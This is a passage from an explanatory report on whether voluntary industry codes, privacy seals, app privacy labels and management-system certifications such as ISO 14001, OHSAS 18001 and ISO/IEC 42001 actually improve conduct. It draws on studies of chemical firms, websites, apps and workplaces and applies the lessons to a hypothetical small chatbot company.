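A likely reason the same code reduced accidents and not pollution is that an explosion injures a company's own workers and destroys its own equipment, whereas most of the harm from toxic emissions falls on other people. In the inequality *c* < *b* + *pL*, preventing accidents has a large private benefit *b*, and the chance *p* of being caught is high because a fatal accident is hard to hide from the authorities. A company in that position mainly needs guidance, which a code can provide. By the same reasoning,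 a chatbot company would more readily adopt a safeguard against false refund promises, which cost its customers money, than one that protected strangers.

### One company's accident and another's share price

The founders of Responsible Care wanted to rescue a reputation that all chemical companies shared. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), measured how much that reputation was worth to investors. They studied 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000. For each of the other firms with chemical operations, they compared the share price over the five days after an accident with the price they would have expected without it.

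| Period | Typical loss to other firms in the same branch after an average accident |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal (1980–84) | 0.3% |
| After Bhopal, before Responsible Care (1985–89) | 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began (1990–2000) | Negligible |

An accident at another firm reduced the market value of a $1 billion company by about $3 million before Bhopal and $11 million after it. Firms that had accidents themselves lost about 1% on average over the whole period, so other firms' losses in the late 1980s were about as large as that average.

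The drop after 1989 occurred mainly because accidents at member firms did less damage to the rest of the industry than before. Barnett and King think the code's public outreach explains this. Members opened their plants to visitors, told local officials about the risks and responded quickly when something went wrong, so an accident came as less of a shock. But when an accident happened, members' shares were no better protected than non-members'.

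Companies could free-ride because those outside the code got the same protection from other firms' accidents as members did, without contributing anything. Very large companies may contribute anyway. King and Lenox give the example of Du Pont, which has such a large stake in the industry's reputation that it gains from improving it even if others shirk. Small chemical makers have a much smaller stake, and in King and Lenox's data small firms were less likely to join. A ten-person chatbot company would have a tiny stake in the reputation of AI products.

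Members could also free-ride by joining and then doing little. Investors became less worried about the industry during the same years that members did not cut pollution any faster than their competitors. Barnett and King attribute the change in investors' views to communication, though better accident prevention may explain some of it.

Their results rest on one disaster and one code, and other things also changed in 1990. Memories of Bhopal were fading, for instance, though adding the time since the disaster to their model explained nothing further. The model accounts for only 1% to 2% of the movement in share prices, which is normal for this kind of study because many other things move shares.

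### Distributors that had to let the auditors in

Chemical distributors buy chemicals from manufacturers and sell them to the businesses that use them. They depend on a few large suppliers, much as an application company depends on its model provider. Their association adopted its own code, the Responsible Distribution Process, in 1991 and enforced it much more strictly than the manufacturers enforced theirs.

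Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice* (2002), compares both codes with those of the American forestry and textile industries. The table shows the codes as they stood in about 2000.

| Code | Required of association members? | Outside check | Penalty for laggards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care (chemical makers) | Yes | Optional review by industry peers and local people | Pressure from other members; no expulsions |
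| Responsible Distribution Process (chemical distributors) | Yes | Compulsory audit every three years | Suspension and expulsion |
| Sustainable Forestry Initiative (forestry and paper) | Yes | Optional | Expulsion possible |
| Encouraging Environmental Excellence (textiles) | No; about a third took part | None | Little beyond peer pressure |

The distributors' association tightened its rules in steps. In 1992 it suspended several companies that had missed the deadline for their first self-assessment, and all of them later complied and rejoined. From 1994 members had to send their environmental policies to an outside verifier. Three refused, and the association ended their memberships in 1995. In 1998 members voted for on-site audits by Science Applications International Corporation, and nine more companies lost their membership for refusing them.

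That makes 12 expulsions, all for refusing a check rather than failing one. Refusal is easy to prove and hard to dispute, so an association can punish it without judging how safely a member stores its chemicals. By April 2000 the auditors had completed more than 120 visits and told only three companies to fix their systems and pay for another audit. The careless firms may have already left, or the audit may have been easy to pass. Outsiders had little chance to find out which, because the association would not name the companies it had expelled and the audit reports usually stayed private.

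Distributors accepted all this because of their suppliers. Responsible Care required manufacturers to check the distributors that handled their products, and manufacturers' contracts gave them the right to inspect. A distributor with many suppliers therefore faced many inspections, each with different questions, and a single audit that all its suppliers might accept would save it trouble. Manufacturers were acting as gatekeepers, meaning companies that many smaller companies depend on and that can refuse to deal with them.

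Nash describes research by Howard and colleagues at 16 mid-sized members of Responsible Care. What the companies did inside their own plants varied widely, and some admitted that they had only written down what they already did. But all 16 had begun auditing the carriers that moved their chemicals, and a handful had dropped distributors that fell short. The companies evidently found it easier to demand better practice from business partners than to change their own.

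Some manufacturers did not think the distributors' audit was enough. It could show that a distributor had a written procedure for unloading hazardous chemicals from a lorry, but not whether staff followed it. A group of 18 manufacturers therefore paid for a further inspection of how distributors actually did the work, and could read the report before signing or renewing a contract.

Nash hypothesizes that codes may work best when large, well-known businesses enforce them on their trading partners. This is plausible, but four codes can't confirm it, because the industries differ in their customers, their hazards and the ambition of their rules as well as in their penalties. Nobody had measured whether distributors under the code had fewer spills than those outside it.

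Such a measurement would need care, because expulsion can improve the members' average without changing any company's conduct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 88 members have two spills a year each and 12 have ten, for an average of 2.96. If the association expels the 12, the average falls by about a third, to 2, even though the expelled companies may still be trading and having ten spills a year each.

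The threat of expulsion changes conduct only if membership is worth keeping. Distributors risked losing suppliers if they were expelled. King and Lenox describe a stronger threat in the American nuclear industry, where an association of plant operators inspects its own members. The association twice reported its findings about a plant to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Responsible Care members faced no comparable threat for polluting too much.

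Sustainable Slopes, a voluntary environmental programme for American ski resorts, is at the other extreme. It relied on resorts to monitor themselves and give assurances that they were following it, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). Rivera and Koerber studied its results in 2006 and, as Li and colleagues report, found no evidence that participating resorts performed better than others. This is consistent with Responsible Care's pollution record, although the two industries have very different hazards. The case is weak evidence about the effect of expulsion in particular, because the programme lacked outside checks as well as expulsion.

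### Compulsory certification

By the time Responsible Care brought in outside auditors, campaigners had embarrassed it twice. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group rang 192 plants belonging to members and asked nine questions about policies that the code required them to make public. Li and colleagues report that 58% responded and that 17% of those, or about 19 plants, answered every question. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the information.

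The association approved compulsory third-party certification in 2002. Members had to obtain it from 2005, with the first round due by the end of 2007, and renew it every three years. Because the rule changed only for members, researchers could compare them with the rest of the industry before and after the change.

In their final paper, *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic compared 1,136 plants inside and outside the code from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no statistically significant average effect on accidents. The companion study, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), found the same for emissions, and that result held under several assumptions about why companies joined.

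After Responsible Care introduced third-party checks, its members' average performance did not measurably improve relative to everyone else's. This fits poorly with a popular view of what had gone wrong. King and Lenox had blamed the lack of informed outsiders who could impose penalties, and in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* King writes that the more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance.

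A result that is not statistically significant does not rule out a modest benefit, but certification may have done little here for several reasons. Li and colleagues argue that companies had already taken the accident precautions that were in their own interest. Growing regulation also left auditors less to add. Vidovic and colleagues cite an estimate that government rules covered 13% of Responsible Care's activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002. Finally, the auditors certified management systems, so they checked that a company set and tracked environmental goals but did not require a plant to get its emissions below any particular level.

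## Privacy seals and app labels: what small online firms say about themselves

Websites and apps resemble the ten-person chatbot company more than chemical plants do. Many come from very small firms, and customers can't see what happens to their data. Privacy seals, which websites buy, and privacy labels, which app stores require, both rely on these firms to describe their own conduct.

A privacy seal is a badge that a site shows beside its registration form or checkout. In the 2000s the best-known seal was TRUSTe's, which Microsoft and eBay displayed. To display it, a site paid up to $7,999 a year, stated how it collected and used personal information, and agreed to take part in TRUSTe's complaints process. According to Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments, so the seal was close to paid self-attestation.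 In 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, endorsed seals of this kind as an alternative to comprehensive privacy regulation.

### The sites behind the seal

Edelman examined whether sites with the seal were more trustworthy than sites without it. He used data on about half a million of the most visited sites from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. He sat on the company's advisory board. SiteAdvisor's software gave every web form a fresh email address and counted the messages each address received. It installed the programs a site offered on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. It also looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to other bad sites. Edelman counted a site as untrustworthy if it failed these tests.

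| Group of sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. One site with the seal belonged to Direct Revenue, whose advertising software sometimes installed itself without consent and was disguised as a printer driver to avoid removal. The gap remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

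TRUSTe (2006) rejected this conclusion when an early version of the study came out, saying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every successful one had to change its policies, practices or website first. If so, the seal may have improved sites that were still worse than average afterwards. Edelman can't rule this out because he had no record of how sites behaved before they applied. His tests also went beyond TRUSTe's rules, which let a site send its users hundreds of emails a week and keep the badge. He argues that users read a seal as a sign of good conduct in general. That is a fair defence of using the tests to judge whether the badge misled people, but they don't show whether TRUSTe's members kept their privacy promises.

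BBBOnLine, the competing seal in the table, came from the Better Business Bureau, a network of local business associations. An applicant had to belong to its local bureau and have a satisfactory record on complaints, and evaluators examined each applicant in detail. BBBOnLine's sites did much better than TRUSTe's, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The evidence that they were better than ordinary sites is weak. Three of the 287 failed, compared with about seven expected at the ordinary rate, and the difference is not statistically significant. Among sites with forms or downloads, Edelman's table shows BBBOnLine's members doing worse than others (again not significantly), although he writes that their advantage held.

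The careful evaluation also kept the scheme small. BBBOnLine reported only 631 certificates in total and had a backlog of applicants. It later stopped accepting new applicants for the privacy seal.

### How a badge becomes bad news

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows what a shopper should have concluded from TRUSTe's badge. Before seeing it, the odds that one of these sites was untrustworthy were about 1 to 39. TRUSTe had certified 50 of the 13,198 untrustworthy sites, or 0.38%, and 874 of the 516,183 trustworthy ones, or 0.17%. An untrustworthy site was therefore 2.24 times as likely to have the seal, and the shopper should multiply the odds by that number:

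(1 ÷ 39) × 2.24 ≈ 1 ÷ 17.5.

Odds of 1 to 17.5 are a probability of 5.4%, the figure in the table.

A badge is good news about its holder only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones:

*P*(seal | trustworthy) > *P*(seal | untrustworthy).

Each of these probabilities is the chance that a site applies multiplied by the chance that it passes. If careless sites are more likely to apply, as adverse selection predicts, the entry check has to reject enough of them to offset this. TRUSTe would have had to turn away 28 more of the 50 untrustworthy sites, and no trustworthy ones, before its badge became even slight evidence that a site was trustworthy.

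Later enforcement could have the same effect by making it risky for a bad site to hold the badge, but TRUSTe did little enforcement. Edelman reports that it had revoked two certificates in ten years, and that it had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. He suggests publishing the complaints and making certifiers liable for their worst mistakes.

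TRUSTe's membership seems to have worsened over time, which King and Lenox did not find at Responsible Care. By Edelman's measure, none of the 28 sites with the seal in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. The 2006 figure is below 5.4%, apparently because it includes less popular sites. Edelman had to judge the earlier members by their later conduct, which assumes that their trustworthiness had not changed. He argues that the reputable companies that launched the seal gave it a good name, and that worse sites could profit from that name because users were slow to notice the decline.

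### The annual reviews TRUSTe skipped

TRUSTe had promised to review every certified company once a year. In November 2014 the FTC alleged that it had missed more than 1,000 of these reviews between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing, paid $200,000 and agreed not to misrepresent its certification process again. *TRUSTe settles charges with US FTC for failures in its privacy seal* (Privacy Laws & Business, 2014) quotes TRUSTe's chief executive as saying that the missed reviews were less than 10% of the total. Most were for clients on two-year contracts, whom TRUSTe had reviewed every other year.

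The payment works out at no more than $200 per missed review. Consumer groups called it "far too low to deter future violations", according to MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC*. The FTC answered that it was a significant portion of what clients had paid TRUSTe for the reviews it never did. But a company that returns only a portion of such fees still profits from skipping the work, unless the publicity drives customers away. The final order, which the FTC (2015) approved after a public comment period, was a stronger deterrent. Each violation of such an order could cost up to $16,000, so another 1,000 missed reviews might have cost TRUSTe as much as $16 million.

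The FTC's case rested on what TRUSTe had said about its own work. The company had promised annual reviews voluntarily, but the promise was still a statement to consumers, so the FTC could treat it as deceptive. A chatbot company that falsely claimed to follow a safety code might run the same legal risk. The chance of being caught looks low, though, since TRUSTe ran the web's best-known seal and its missed reviews still went back eight years by the time it settled.

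### Labels that developers fill in

Apple introduced privacy labels in December 2020 and Google followed in 2022. Developers declare what data their apps collect and why, and on Google Play they also declare what data the apps share with others. The store shows these declarations to users before they download the app.

App stores require labels, so the companies that fill them in did not choose to join, as they would with a voluntary code. But the companies still attest to their own practices. Apple has said it does not verify the labels, and Google's review catches only some errors. An advantage of self-attestation is that it can cover a huge number of companies. Khandelwal, Nayak and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking Privacy Labels*, counted about 539,000 labelled apps on Google Play in May 2023, ten months after the deadline, but more than half of the apps in their sample had no label.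 The share with one rose from 39% among the least downloaded apps to 100% among the most downloaded.

Researchers can test a label by running the app and recording what it sends. In the latest such test, *AVP-Inspect* (Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues, 2026) used a device that imitates a Bluetooth mouse and keyboard to operate 324 apps on Apple's Vision Pro headset for 20 minutes each. It compared each app's traffic with its label, its privacy policy and a file that describes its data use to Apple. It found at least one undisclosed or wrongly described data flow in 188 apps, which is 58% of those tested and 76% of the 247 that sent any data. Apple reproduced the findings.

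Studies of phone apps found similar or higher rates:

- Xiao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Lalaine*, found faulty labels on 3,423 of 5,102 iPhone apps, or 67%. They concentrated on apps that used sensitive functions of the phone or whose labels clashed with their privacy policies, so the rate among all apps may be lower.
- Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues (2024), in *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here*, found discrepancies in 81% of almost 5,000 Android apps. This is probably too high, because they counted data as soon as an app accessed it, while Google exempts data that never leaves the phone. Their figure for undisclosed sharing, which they measured from network traffic, was 43%.

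Other researchers compare an app's label with its privacy policy, which takes less work but only tests one statement against another. Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues (2026), in *PrivPRISM*, found mismatches in 53% of 7,770 popular Android games and 61% of 1,711 other apps. Khatun and Bello (2026), in *Disclosure Divergence*, found that the labels of over 90% of 6,051 Android apps left out something in the policy. They used a language model to check 14 categories of data per app, so small errors add up. If the model read each category correctly 95% of the time (an invented figure) and its errors were independent, about half of the apps whose labels matched their policies would wrongly show a mismatch.

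The exact rate is therefore uncertain, but every one of these studies found problems at more than half of the apps it examined.

### Inability and unwillingness

A label may be wrong because the developer can't fill it in correctly or doesn't want to. A developer who doesn't know what the app's advertising code transmits believes the label is right, so the threat of a fine does little until somebody points out the mistake. Tools and clearer forms would help by lowering *c*, the cost of getting it right. Deterring a developer who hides tracking because users dislike it takes a higher chance of being caught or a larger penalty.

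There is a lot of evidence that small developers are often unable to label their apps accurately. *Challenges in Android Data Disclosure* (Khedkar et al., 2026) surveyed 41 Android developers and examined 172 online discussions among 642 others. Developers were fairly confident that they knew what data their apps collected, but much less confident about how to report it on Google's form. About 37% of those surveyed did not sort their data into Google's categories at all. One used ChatGPT to complete the form because lawyers cost too much. Larger firms struggle too. Earlier work by the same group found that none of the 20 most downloaded apps on Google Play had an accurate label.

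The most common topic in the discussions was code from other companies, which developers add to their apps for advertising, analytics or payments. A developer is responsible for declaring what this code collects, but often has to rely on what the supplier says it collects. Xiao and colleagues checked the instructions that 18 prominent suppliers gave developers for filling in Apple's label, and found that 14 suppliers' instructions were wrong, incomplete or vague. One supplier's code collected precise locations from 76 apps, but the supplier did not tell developers to declare this in its instructions.

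Developers can correct this kind of error with help. *Matcha* (2024) describes a tool that helps them write accurate privacy labels. In a trial, it corrected errors for eight developers who had misunderstood Google's categories, seven who were mistaken about third-party code, and seven who had forgotten something. One had forgotten that his app contained Google's advertising code.

Other developers knew that their answers were wrong or did not much care. Some told Khandelwal and colleagues that they had submitted whatever form Google would accept, and some declared data they did not collect because they believed Google penalised only omissions. *The Overview of Privacy Labels and their Compatibility with Privacy Policies* (2023), which apparently draws on the same round of emails, gives a rough idea of the proportions. Of 130 developers who had first declared that they collected or shared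 no data and later changed their label to declare that they did, 74% had realised that outside code was collecting it, and 12% had not understood the process and had picked any option that Google accepted.

These replies probably understate deliberate concealment, since a developer who has lied on a label has little reason to tell a researcher. Only ten of the 119 developers whom Xiong and colleagues contacted had replied. Confusion should produce errors in both directions, while concealment produces only omissions. In Khatun and Bello's data, the label left out sharing that the policy mentioned in 26% of comparisons, and the reverse happened in 5%. Concealment could explain this imbalance, but so could developers forgetting about outside code, or lawyers writing policies that permit more than the company does, as they often do. Arkalakis and colleagues traced 41% of discrepancies to the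 app's own code, which are harder to blame on a supplier, though a developer can still misread Google's definitions. Developers' inability to fill in labels correctly seems to explain a large share of the wrong ones, and nobody has a good estimate of how many are lies.

For an application company, the most important outside code is the AI model. In *What's On Your Mind?*, Georgiou, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied 25 popular mental health and coaching apps, many of them built around chatbots. The privacy policies of 14 said that another company's AI processed users' data, but only five of those named the company. The researchers warn against treating such gaps as proof of misconduct, because developers may have copied standard wording or added outside code without examining it.

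### Whether seals and labels help anyway

A flawed label might still be useful if it informs some customers. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) cites research in which labels that disclosed sensitive data reduced demand for an app. Edelman cites evidence that online merchants with seals could charge more without losing customers. So at least some people respond to these signals, but *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (2023) cites a study in which most users were unaware of Apple's labels. And if customers avoid apps whose developers admit to collecting sensitive data, while nobody checks the developers who deny it, developers lose sales by labelling their apps honestly.

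Labels might also prompt companies to collect less. One developer in Khedkar and colleagues' survey avoided collecting data to avoid dealing with the form, and said this made the app worse to use. But *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* reports on a comparison of 1,759 iPhone apps before and after Apple introduced labels, which concluded that the labels had not changed how apps used data. The comparison did not include similar apps without the requirement, so it isn't conclusive, but it is the closest thing here to a measurement of the labels' effect.

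A published label at least gives outsiders a specific claim to test, and testing is getting faster. In a trial on 50 apps, Xiong and colleagues' system found 151 of the 157 violations people had found by hand. At 20 minutes per app, one headset could test all 324 apps in four and a half days, about the time the invented inspector from earlier needed for a single company. With little effort, an app store could use such a system to raise a violator's chance of being caught. The system would work less well on the chatbot company, which might pass shoppers' messages to its model provider from its own server. A test that records only what leaves the shopper's device would miss those transfers.

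## Management-system certificates: evidence that some voluntary standards do improve conduct

TRUSTe mostly took its applicants' word for how they handled data. To get a certificate under an international management-system standard, a company normally has to let an outside auditor examine how it works, both before certification and every year afterwards. The certification that Responsible Care made compulsory in 2005 was of this type and had no measurable effect on emissions or accidents, but some other certificates have a better record.

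A management-system standard requires a company to set its own goals for one part of its operations, make named people responsible for them, check its progress and correct what goes wrong. ISO 14001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) launched in 1996, covers environmental management. OHSAS 18001 covered safety at work and became the basis for the current standard, ISO 45001. A factory with 30 injuries a year could hold the safety certificate, and one with three could be refused it, because certification depends on whether the factory has a system for recording injuries, investigating their causes and planning to reduce them.

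### Air-pollution law and ISO 14001

Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied 3,709 American plants that the Clean Air Act regulated as major sources of pollution. By the end of 2001, 151 of them had ISO 14001 certificates. Their outcome measure was the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed a plant as breaking air-pollution rules.

The simple comparison is unimpressive. Certified plants were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%. But Potoski and Prakash also modelled which plants joined, and estimated that certification cut a plant's time out of compliance by 7.7 percentage points, or about 28 days a year. (They round this to 25 days.) The two results fit together only if the plants that joined would otherwise have done worse than the rest:

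raw gap (−1.1) = selection effect (+6.6) + treatment effect (−7.7).

On these figures, the certified plants would have spent about 19% of their time out of compliance without the standard. The split is approximate because the paper also gives an average of 11.4% for all plants, which can't be right if 96% of them averaged 12.5%.

Plants that had broken the rules about half the time in 1995 and 1996 were nearly twice as likely to get a certificate as plants that had always or never complied. Potoski and Prakash suggest that plants with perfect records had little to gain in reputation, and that the cost may have outweighed the benefit for the worst plants.

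The estimated benefit is uncertain, with a 95% range of roughly 1 to 14 percentage points, or 4 to 52 days a year. The model also assumes that a plant's earlier emissions affect its later compliance only by making it more or less likely to join. That is doubtful, since bad management could cause both high emissions and broken rules. The result holds without this assumption, but only under another one about how the unmeasured differences between plants are distributed.

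The outcome measure is also a problem because it relied on regulators to decide which plants were out of compliance. All nine regulators whom Potoski and Prakash interviewed saw the certificate as a sign of some commitment, and an official who thinks well of a plant may settle a problem with a phone call and never record a violation. So the results are decent evidence that certification improved plants' recorded compliance, but somewhat weaker evidence that it improved their conduct.

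### Injuries and OHSAS 18001

Injury counts depend less on an official's opinion. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certifiers' private records with the injury data that American workplaces report to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Martin Cottam, who chairs ISO's committee on workplace safety, said in LRQA's podcast *ISO 45001* (2022) that ten certifiers had supplied details of about 1,300 certificates for an earlier version of the study. LRQA sells certification.

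Safer workplaces were more likely to adopt the standard. In the earlier version, each additional injury or illness at a workplace was associated with 21% lower odds of adopting it within two years. For each additional case serious enough to cause lost working time, the odds were 36% lower. The researchers then matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones, compared how the two groups changed, and estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%.

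To separate the two effects, suppose ordinary workplaces have 10 injuries a year, those about to get certified have 8, and certification then cuts the 8 by 20%, to 6.4. A customer comparing certified suppliers with the rest sees 36% fewer injuries and can reasonably treat the certificate as a sign of a safer supplier. A government deciding whether to promote the standard should count only the fall from 8 to 6.4.

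The estimate would still be too high if some workplaces hired a good safety manager who both applied for the certificate and reduced injuries in other ways. Companies must report injuries by law, but they do the counting themselves. A certified workplace might record injuries more thoroughly, which would hide part of the benefit, or discourage workers from reporting them, which would exaggerate it. Even so, this is the best evidence here that a voluntary standard can reduce harm. *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) also found that safety improved after certification at 211 listed American manufacturers.

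A large Danish study found no such improvement. Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work*, compared 805 workplaces that adopted certified safety systems with 12,297 similar ones that did not. Two years before certification, the adopters already had a 14% lower risk of severe accidents. Three years after certification, their risk was 15% lower, so almost all of the gap existed beforehand. The standard may still have caused some of the early gap, because companies improve their safety while they prepare for the first audit.

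The Danish and American results may differ because of what the certificate replaced. Denmark exempted certified workplaces from labour inspectorate visits, according to *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts between adopters and non-adopters* (Uhrenholdt Madsen, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2022). Certification audits therefore replaced those visits. Danish law also required every workplace to assess its risks, which is much of what the standard requires.

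*OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) is the only outcome study here with many small firms. It used interviews at 5,147 companies in Spain, 58% of which had fewer than 50 employees. Certified companies had 54 minor accidents per 1,000 employees and uncertified companies had 62, but the difference was not statistically significant. After adjusting for industry and size, the researchers found a small, statistically significant association between certification and fewer minor accidents, but no association with fewer serious ones. Fatal accidents were more common at certified companies, mainly in mining and manufacturing.

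Certificates were more common in dangerous industries such as construction. This can be true alongside the apparently opposite American selection effect, because the safest building firms may be the ones that get certified even if building firms generally have more accidents than offices.

The Spanish results deserve less weight than the others. The study has no data from before certification, so it can't isolate the effect of certification. It also counts 37% of the companies as certified, which is hard to believe. At that rate, the 1.1 million Spanish companies from which the sample was drawn would have held over 400,000 certificates, while Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) reports 542,527 worldwide for the successor standard. The sample contained too many large firms, which explains part of the excess, but some managers probably claimed certificates they did not have.

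### What certified companies do day to day

An average effect can hide companies that get the certificate and change little. Uhrenholdt Madsen and colleagues surveyed 630 certified and 1,917 uncertified Danish workplaces about their procedures, such as management priorities and risk assessments, and about practical measures, such as safety instruction and accident prevention. In the table, a workplace is weak on procedures or practical measures if its score would put it in the bottom 40% of uncertified workplaces.

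| Procedures | Practical measures | Certified | Uncertified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 69% | 45% |
| Strong | Weak | 15% | 15% |
| Weak | Strong | 10% | 15% |
| Weak | Weak | 7% | 25% |

Uhrenholdt Madsen and colleagues suspect that some certified workplaces with good procedures but weak practical measures adopted the standard only symbolically, for appearance's sake. However, an equal share of uncertified workplaces had the same combination. Among workplaces with strong procedures, 18% of the certified ones were weak in practice, compared with 25% of the uncertified ones, so certification does not seem to make empty paperwork more common. The 7% of certified workplaces that were weak on both counts are more worrying, because an auditor had passed them. All of these answers came from managers and staff at the workplaces, who may have overstated how well they were doing.

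How seriously a company takes the standard seems to matter for results. Aravind and Christmann (2011), as reported by Ferron Vilchez (2016), found that plants with ISO 14001 certificates that had put little time or money into maintaining their systems had about the same environmental performance as uncertified plants. Plants that followed the standard closely did better than uncertified ones, but certified plants as a whole did not differ significantly from uncertified ones. Perhaps the standard helps only those who apply it properly, or perhaps well-run plants both apply standards properly and pollute less. A customer who sees only the certificate can't tell which plants follow the standard closely.

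### Why certificates might do better than pledges

Outside audits are the obvious difference between these certificates and codes such as the early Responsible Care. Potoski and Prakash think audits deter deliberate shirking, while the management system helps companies that break rules out of ignorance. The managers and regulators they interviewed often said the same about audits. But Responsible Care's results after 2005 suggest that audits can't be the whole explanation. The audited company also usually chooses and pays the auditor.

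Renewal makes it harder to write a policy once and forget it, because a company has to produce fresh records for each visit. But renewal is only a mild threat. Potoski and Prakash found no apparent mechanism in ISO 14001 for punishing members that fell short, and a company could keep its certificate without showing that it complied better with the law.

Customers can make the certificate worth keeping. Ford required its suppliers to have ISO 14001, so a parts maker that lost its certificate risked losing Ford's business. This raises *L*, the loss if someone catches the company without its safeguards. Such a requirement works only if the audit can detect missing safeguards.

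The effect of ISO 14001 probably depends a great deal on the law behind it. Potoski and Prakash measured compliance with rules that government inspectors were already enforcing, and found that plants with more inspections were more likely to join. They do not claim that the standard would work if those rules were weaker. A management system can help a company meet a legal limit, but where there is no limit the company chooses its own target.

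Like explosions at the chemical makers, workplace accidents cost the company money and staff. That may be why OHSAS 18001 has some of the better results. None of these studies varied audits, renewal, customer demand or law separately, so how much each contributes is a matter of judgement.

### The certificate for AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies the same method to AI. It requires a company to adopt an AI policy, assess its risks, monitor its performance and correct faults. The company must also assess a system's effects on people and society where these could be serious. Independent certifiers carry out the audits, and a certificate typically lasts three years with annual checks, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). A separate standard for the certifiers, *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (iTeh Standards, 2025), came out in July 2025.

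The ten-person chatbot company could meet the standard by setting a target of no more than one wrong refund answer in 100, checking a sample every month and fixing the bot when it missed the target. A competitor that accepted one wrong answer in ten might get the same certificate. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the certificate shows that a process has been audited, not that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. It also does not automatically mean that a company complies with the EU's AI Act, according to *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026).

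There seems to be no reliable published price for a company with ten to fifty staff. Potoski and Prakash cite a range of $25,000 to more than $100,000 per plant for setting up ISO 14001 and passing the first audit, but those figures are for industrial sites around 2000. Staff time may be the larger burden, and it would weigh most on the smallest companies.

Companies that already run other management systems have less to do. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how TVS SCS UK, a supply-chain company, began by mapping the AI standard onto systems it already had, including one for information security. iomtoday.co.im's *Isle of Man firm secures ISO certification for AI governance* (2026) reports that Dynascale, which sells AI and workforce software, had one audit for both the AI and information-security standards. A ten-person start-up often has no such system to build on.

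Few companies appear to have the certificate. The Malaysian technology company Aventra Group said in October 2026 that it was one of fewer than 400 certified organisations worldwide, in a press release that LiveNews.co.nz carried as *Among the Giants* (2026). Aventra gives no source for the figure and benefits from a low one. But even ten times as many would be far fewer than the 676,232 ISO 14001 certificates that Global STD lists for 2024. The early holders include large companies such as AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which got its certificate in November 2024 and passed its first annual check a year later with no findings.

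Aventra got certified to win customers. It says the certificate lets customers "entirely bypass" reviews of a new supplier that can take months. Customer demand for certification could make it worth the cost to a small application company. But a customer that skips its own review loses a chance to discover that the chatbot invents refunds. Danish inspectors similarly stopped visiting certified workplaces. The certificate improves scrutiny only if the auditor checks more thoroughly than the customer would have.

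No study seems to have compared incidents at companies with and without the AI certificate. *CORTEX* (2025) cites empirical work on the standard, some of it suggesting that adoption can improve how companies govern AI. Better governance might reduce harm, but researchers would need to measure that separately.

Such a measurement may be a long way off, even if certificates become common. The American studies were possible because plants had compliance records with regulators and workplaces had to report injuries, whether or not they were certified. Small chatbot companies have no comparable duty to report wrong answers.

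## Auditors chosen by the firms they audit: Indian factories and technology start-ups

A company that wants an ISO certificate usually chooses and pays its own auditor. An auditor that reports serious faults may lose the client to a more lenient competitor, and other companies may avoid it if they hear that it is strict. Auditors therefore have a financial reason to pass everyone.

Let *F* be the future profit an auditor loses by failing a client, *s* the money it saves by skipping tests, *q* the chance that somebody exposes a false report, and *D* what exposure would cost the auditor. An auditor that cares only about money reports honestly when

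*F* + *s* < *qD*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that failing a client costs an auditor $8,000 in future profit, skipping the tests saves $2,000, and being caught would cost it $100,000 in lost business. An honest audit is then more profitable only if the chance of being caught is above 10%. If nobody repeats the auditor's work, the chance could be far lower.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment in Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state, to test what happens when someone other than the audited firm chooses the auditor, pays it and checks its work (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

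### Audits that cost less than the measurements

Since 1996 Gujarat has required plants that could cause a lot of pollution to submit an outside audit every year. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who had to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the plant's air and water emissions, and send the results to the state's pollution regulator. Unlike a voluntary code, the audit was required by law, but it created the same conflict of interest.

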